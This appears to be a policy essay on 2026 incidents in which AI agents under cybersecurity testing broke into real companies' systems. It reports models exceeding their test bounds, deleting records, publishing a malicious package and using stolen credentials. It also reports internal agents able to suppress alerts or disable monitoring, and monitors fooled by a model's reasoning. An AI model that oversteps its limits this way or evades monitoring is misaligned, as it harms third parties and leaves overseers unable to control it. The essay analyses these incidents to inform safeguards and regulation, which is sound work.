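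Other vendors' safeguards slowed the investigation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their protections blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. Defenders have to apply to join, so they could overlook the programme as easily as any opt-in setting.

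### One testing company and three developers

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began, had identified three incidents by the following day, and began notifying the organisations involved on 27 July. In August it found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

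- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abandon its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target. It gained access to several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used.
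- An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

The same outside company, Irregular, had built all four test environments. None should have had internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models they were offline and did not say which systems were off limits. Neither company had checked every connection beforehand, and neither was monitoring these runs live.

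Meta and Google also used Irregular. Meta confirmed the hack on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July and later said it had fixed all known problems. Google contacted the affected companies but did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had felt it did not need to disclose them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

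Barth and colleagues' case for reacting to attacks assumes that the defender sees each one, but nobody noticed the January incident for about seven months. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach about the later incidents had not noticed anything either, so they could not have asked for a safeguard. If Anthropic or Irregular had spotted the open connection in January, they could probably have prevented Anthropic's three later incidents, and Irregular might have prevented Google's.

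The speed of Anthropic's review also supports Gordon and colleagues' argument for sharing information about attacks. Google's seven weeks of public silence probably did little harm to Irregular's clients, who already knew. But it left developers that used other testing companies with one less reason to check their own environments.

### What the earlier warnings covered

The general danger was publicly known well before 2026. In 2016 OpenAI published an example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a game-playing program circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing a boat race. In September 2024, OpenAI's safety report on its o1 models described a hacking test whose target had failed to start. The model got into the system that ran the test and retrieved the flag it had been asked to find. The incident harmed no outsiders, but it showed that a model stuck on a broken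 test might go beyond its limits.

Anthropic had warnings from its own models, and says its earlier safety reports described milder forms of the same recklessness, including Claude Mythos Preview's search for user credentials. Hugging Face was breached in 2024, and the intruders may have obtained secrets that users stored there, according to *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024). That was a weaker warning because it affected a different part of the site.

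California's attorney general calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). One of METR's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. These views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish foreseeing the type of danger from foreseeing its scale. OpenAI could have expected an agent to leave a broken test, but few people had predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate in an attack. Live monitoring would have been a sensible precaution against either.

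Anticipatory security work can also be misdirected. In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive because it expected its models and its use of agents to outgrow its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the work overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. Böhme and Moore's model predicts this kind of waste when a defender doesn't know which point is weakest. The drive may still have prevented other incidents.

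### How the developers changed their tests

By 26 August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also tightened isolation and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The break-in was not the only reason for the stronger safeguards, which OpenAI attributes partly to Astra, the model it later rated Critical for cyberattacks.

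Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to probe or escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to:

- confirm before every test that the environment is sealed
- check that the task has a solution
- tell the model which systems it may attack
- monitor each run live

By 31 August its hacking tests were running again under these rules.

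The table gives the usual dates. The hazard for the two developers is a model leaving the bounds of a hacking test.

| Date | OpenAI, monitoring of tests | Anthropic, live blocking in hacking tests | Hugging Face, closed entry routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | September 2024 | September 2024 | Not established |
| First harm | 9 July 2026 | January 2026 | 11 July 2026 |
| Availability | Before July 2026, for other work (a lead) | August 2026 (7 months) | By 16 July 2026 (5 days) |
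| Default | By 26 August 2026 (about 7 weeks) | By 31 August 2026 (7 months) | By 16 July 2026 (5 days) |
| Coverage | By 26 August 2026, for work that had resumed | By 31 August 2026, for its own hacking tests | By 16 July 2026 (5 days) |

Anthropic took seven months mostly because it failed to notice the problem. Once it began its review, it put the new rules in place in less than six weeks. The changes were also easy to impose, because each developer controlled its own tests and no customer had built anything on the old arrangement.

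The new measures may still fail. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On 4 August the UK's AISI disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access and could not be run in a sealed environment.

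Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were not in one. It then tested its monitors on the transcripts. The live blocking system reliably caught the behaviour, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other AI supervisors, such as Microsoft's Guardian Agents, could make the same mistake.

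### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic also changed how it monitors customers' use of its models. Many banks, hospitals and law firms had used Claude under zero data retention, so Anthropic checked each request and then discarded it. This protects confidential data, but it hides misuse spread over many requests, such as hundreds of slightly different jailbreak attempts. Requests sent with a customer's stolen access key may also look ordinary one at a time.

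Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* replaced zero retention with 30 days of storage for the company's most capable models from 9 June 2026. Regulated customers objected because adding Anthropic to the companies that hold their data meant notifying their own clients and rewriting contracts. Some also could not let outsiders read legal or medical material.

On 1 September the company announced a compromise, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It works like this:

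1. The customer can keep the activity records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of those records for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop weapons.
3. A warning goes to the customer's staff, who investigate it. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the records.

Customers and harm prompted different parts of this. Anthropic initiated the monitoring over time, and said in September that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse in recent months. The break-ins that companies disclosed in July cannot explain the monitoring, because the retention rule was already in force. Customers got Anthropic to change who stores and reads the records. More than 100 of them took part in the design, including eight members of a group representing the largest US banks.

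Competition may also have mattered. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, says Anthropic backed away from its rule after enterprises pushed back.

Anthropic's response to the customers' request weakened a safeguard before improving one. Anthropic planned to make the new system broadly available later in the autumn, and in the meantime gave eligible customers zero retention on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Until a customer moves to the new system, Anthropic can check that customer's individual requests but cannot connect them over time.

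The final design could still protect more people than the June rule did, since some regulated firms would not have used the models under that rule. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that each customer now has to staff its own queue of alerts. The large banks that helped design the system can do that more easily than a small clinic.

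### California's lawsuit and SB 53

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September, sent it a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November, four months after the break-in. The suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances that were written long before AI agents existed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

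OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to its published reports and new safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point is fair, since Anthropic, Google and Meta had break-ins too. The reply is less persuasive on disclosure, if the complaint's figures are right.

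Bonta wants a judge to order changes, which could come long after those OpenAI made itself. An order could still be useful, because OpenAI can withdraw a voluntary safeguard at any time. Boone also reports OpenAI's October disclosure that some of its internal agents could suppress alerts or disable monitoring, so the August changes had not resolved the problem.

The penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000. A court could count violations differently. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the practices, which could matter much more, but he would have to prove which profits came from them.

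California already had a law for developers like these. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

SB 53's duties began six months before the July attack on Hugging Face, which is unusually early for a law. But the legislators were mainly preparing for a different kind of harm, and they defined a critical incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore argue that it did not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

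### Europe's early law and its late amendment

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their makers have to manage risks, keep logs, and design the systems to allow human oversight and resist attacks. Some of the harms the Act addresses had already happened by then, as in the 2010s, when a risk-scoring system contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of Dutch families who received childcare benefits. But the Act came before many newer products, including most agent platforms.

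Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

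A 16-month delay can leave gaps in coverage for much longer, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Moving the date therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply, much as Amazon's new default left existing storage buckets unchanged.

The same amendment banned nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, with effect from 2 December 2026. The hazard date is June 2019, when an app called DeepNude became public. By July 2020, users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. Legislators acted only after users of the social network X began using its AI system, Grok, in late December 2025 to produce sexualised images of women and children on a huge scale. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted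 the feature in January, but reporters still found ways around the limits.

The table gives each lag in calendar months from the harm beside it.

| Harm | Official response | Enacted or filed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes on Telegram, by July 2020 | EU ban on nudification apps | July 2026 (72) | December 2026 (77) |
| Fake nudes made with Grok, December 2025 | EU ban on nudification apps | July 2026 (7) | December 2026 (12) |
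| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | California SB 53 | September 2025 (−10) | January 2026 (−6) |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | California's lawsuit | November 2026 (4) | Pending |

After Grok drew wide attention to the harm, the EU took a year to ban the apps, less time than California took to pass its first breach law. The ban still came too late for the women whose pictures had circulated since 2020. Both laws passed faster because a bill was already in progress. In the EU, legislators added the ban to an amendment that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 for other reasons.

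Developers changed their tests faster than any legislature could have, but only after they knew about the harm. They also had a direct interest in keeping control of their models. A company that sells a nudification app has no such interest because it sells the harm itself, so waiting for its customers to demand a safeguard would never produce one.

### Work on standards for agents

The US government has mostly chosen voluntary measures. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it started an initiative to develop agent standards. This work began before the attack on Hugging Face, but NIST's standards are binding only if a law or contract adopts them.

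In May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their strongest models before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. Such evaluations can reveal a dangerous ability before a model is released, but they also mean more tests of powerful models, each of which needs a properly sealed environment.

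### Rules that come before the standards

The main argument for postponing Europe's duties was that companies had no workable way to show they were complying. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but leaves the details to technical standards, which were unfinished. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants would have had to guess what an inspector would accept. Large companies can pay lawyers to make that guess, but a small one might leave the market. California's governor raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024, saying that rules should rest on evidence about actual risks.

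Anthropic's incidents add to the case for waiting to legislate. A legislator who wrote a rule from its July account would have focused on misconfigured environments. By September, Anthropic was also blaming the models' reasoning and had found that reading this reasoning afterwards, one possible remedy, could fail. A law passed in August that required such monitoring might have made an unreliable tool the legal standard.

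But while the standards are unfinished, outsiders bear much of the loss. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and the owners of the 15 systems that installed Claude's package had no say in how Anthropic ran its tests. Job applicants cannot choose the software that screens them. In the economic models, a developer that bears only part of the damage waits too long, and postponing the rules does not increase that part. Postponement may also slow work on the standards, because the companies that help to write them have less reason to hurry if the deadline moves when a standard is unfinished.

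Some useful rules don't depend on further research. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and by 31 August had told its testing partners to confirm that an environment is sealed before each run. Engineers could have made that check in 2024. A duty to tell a system's owner that a model has broken into it would be even simpler, and California has had a similar rule for stolen personal data since 2003. The case for waiting is strongest for rules that prescribe how to make a model behave well, because developers don't yet know how to guarantee it. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.
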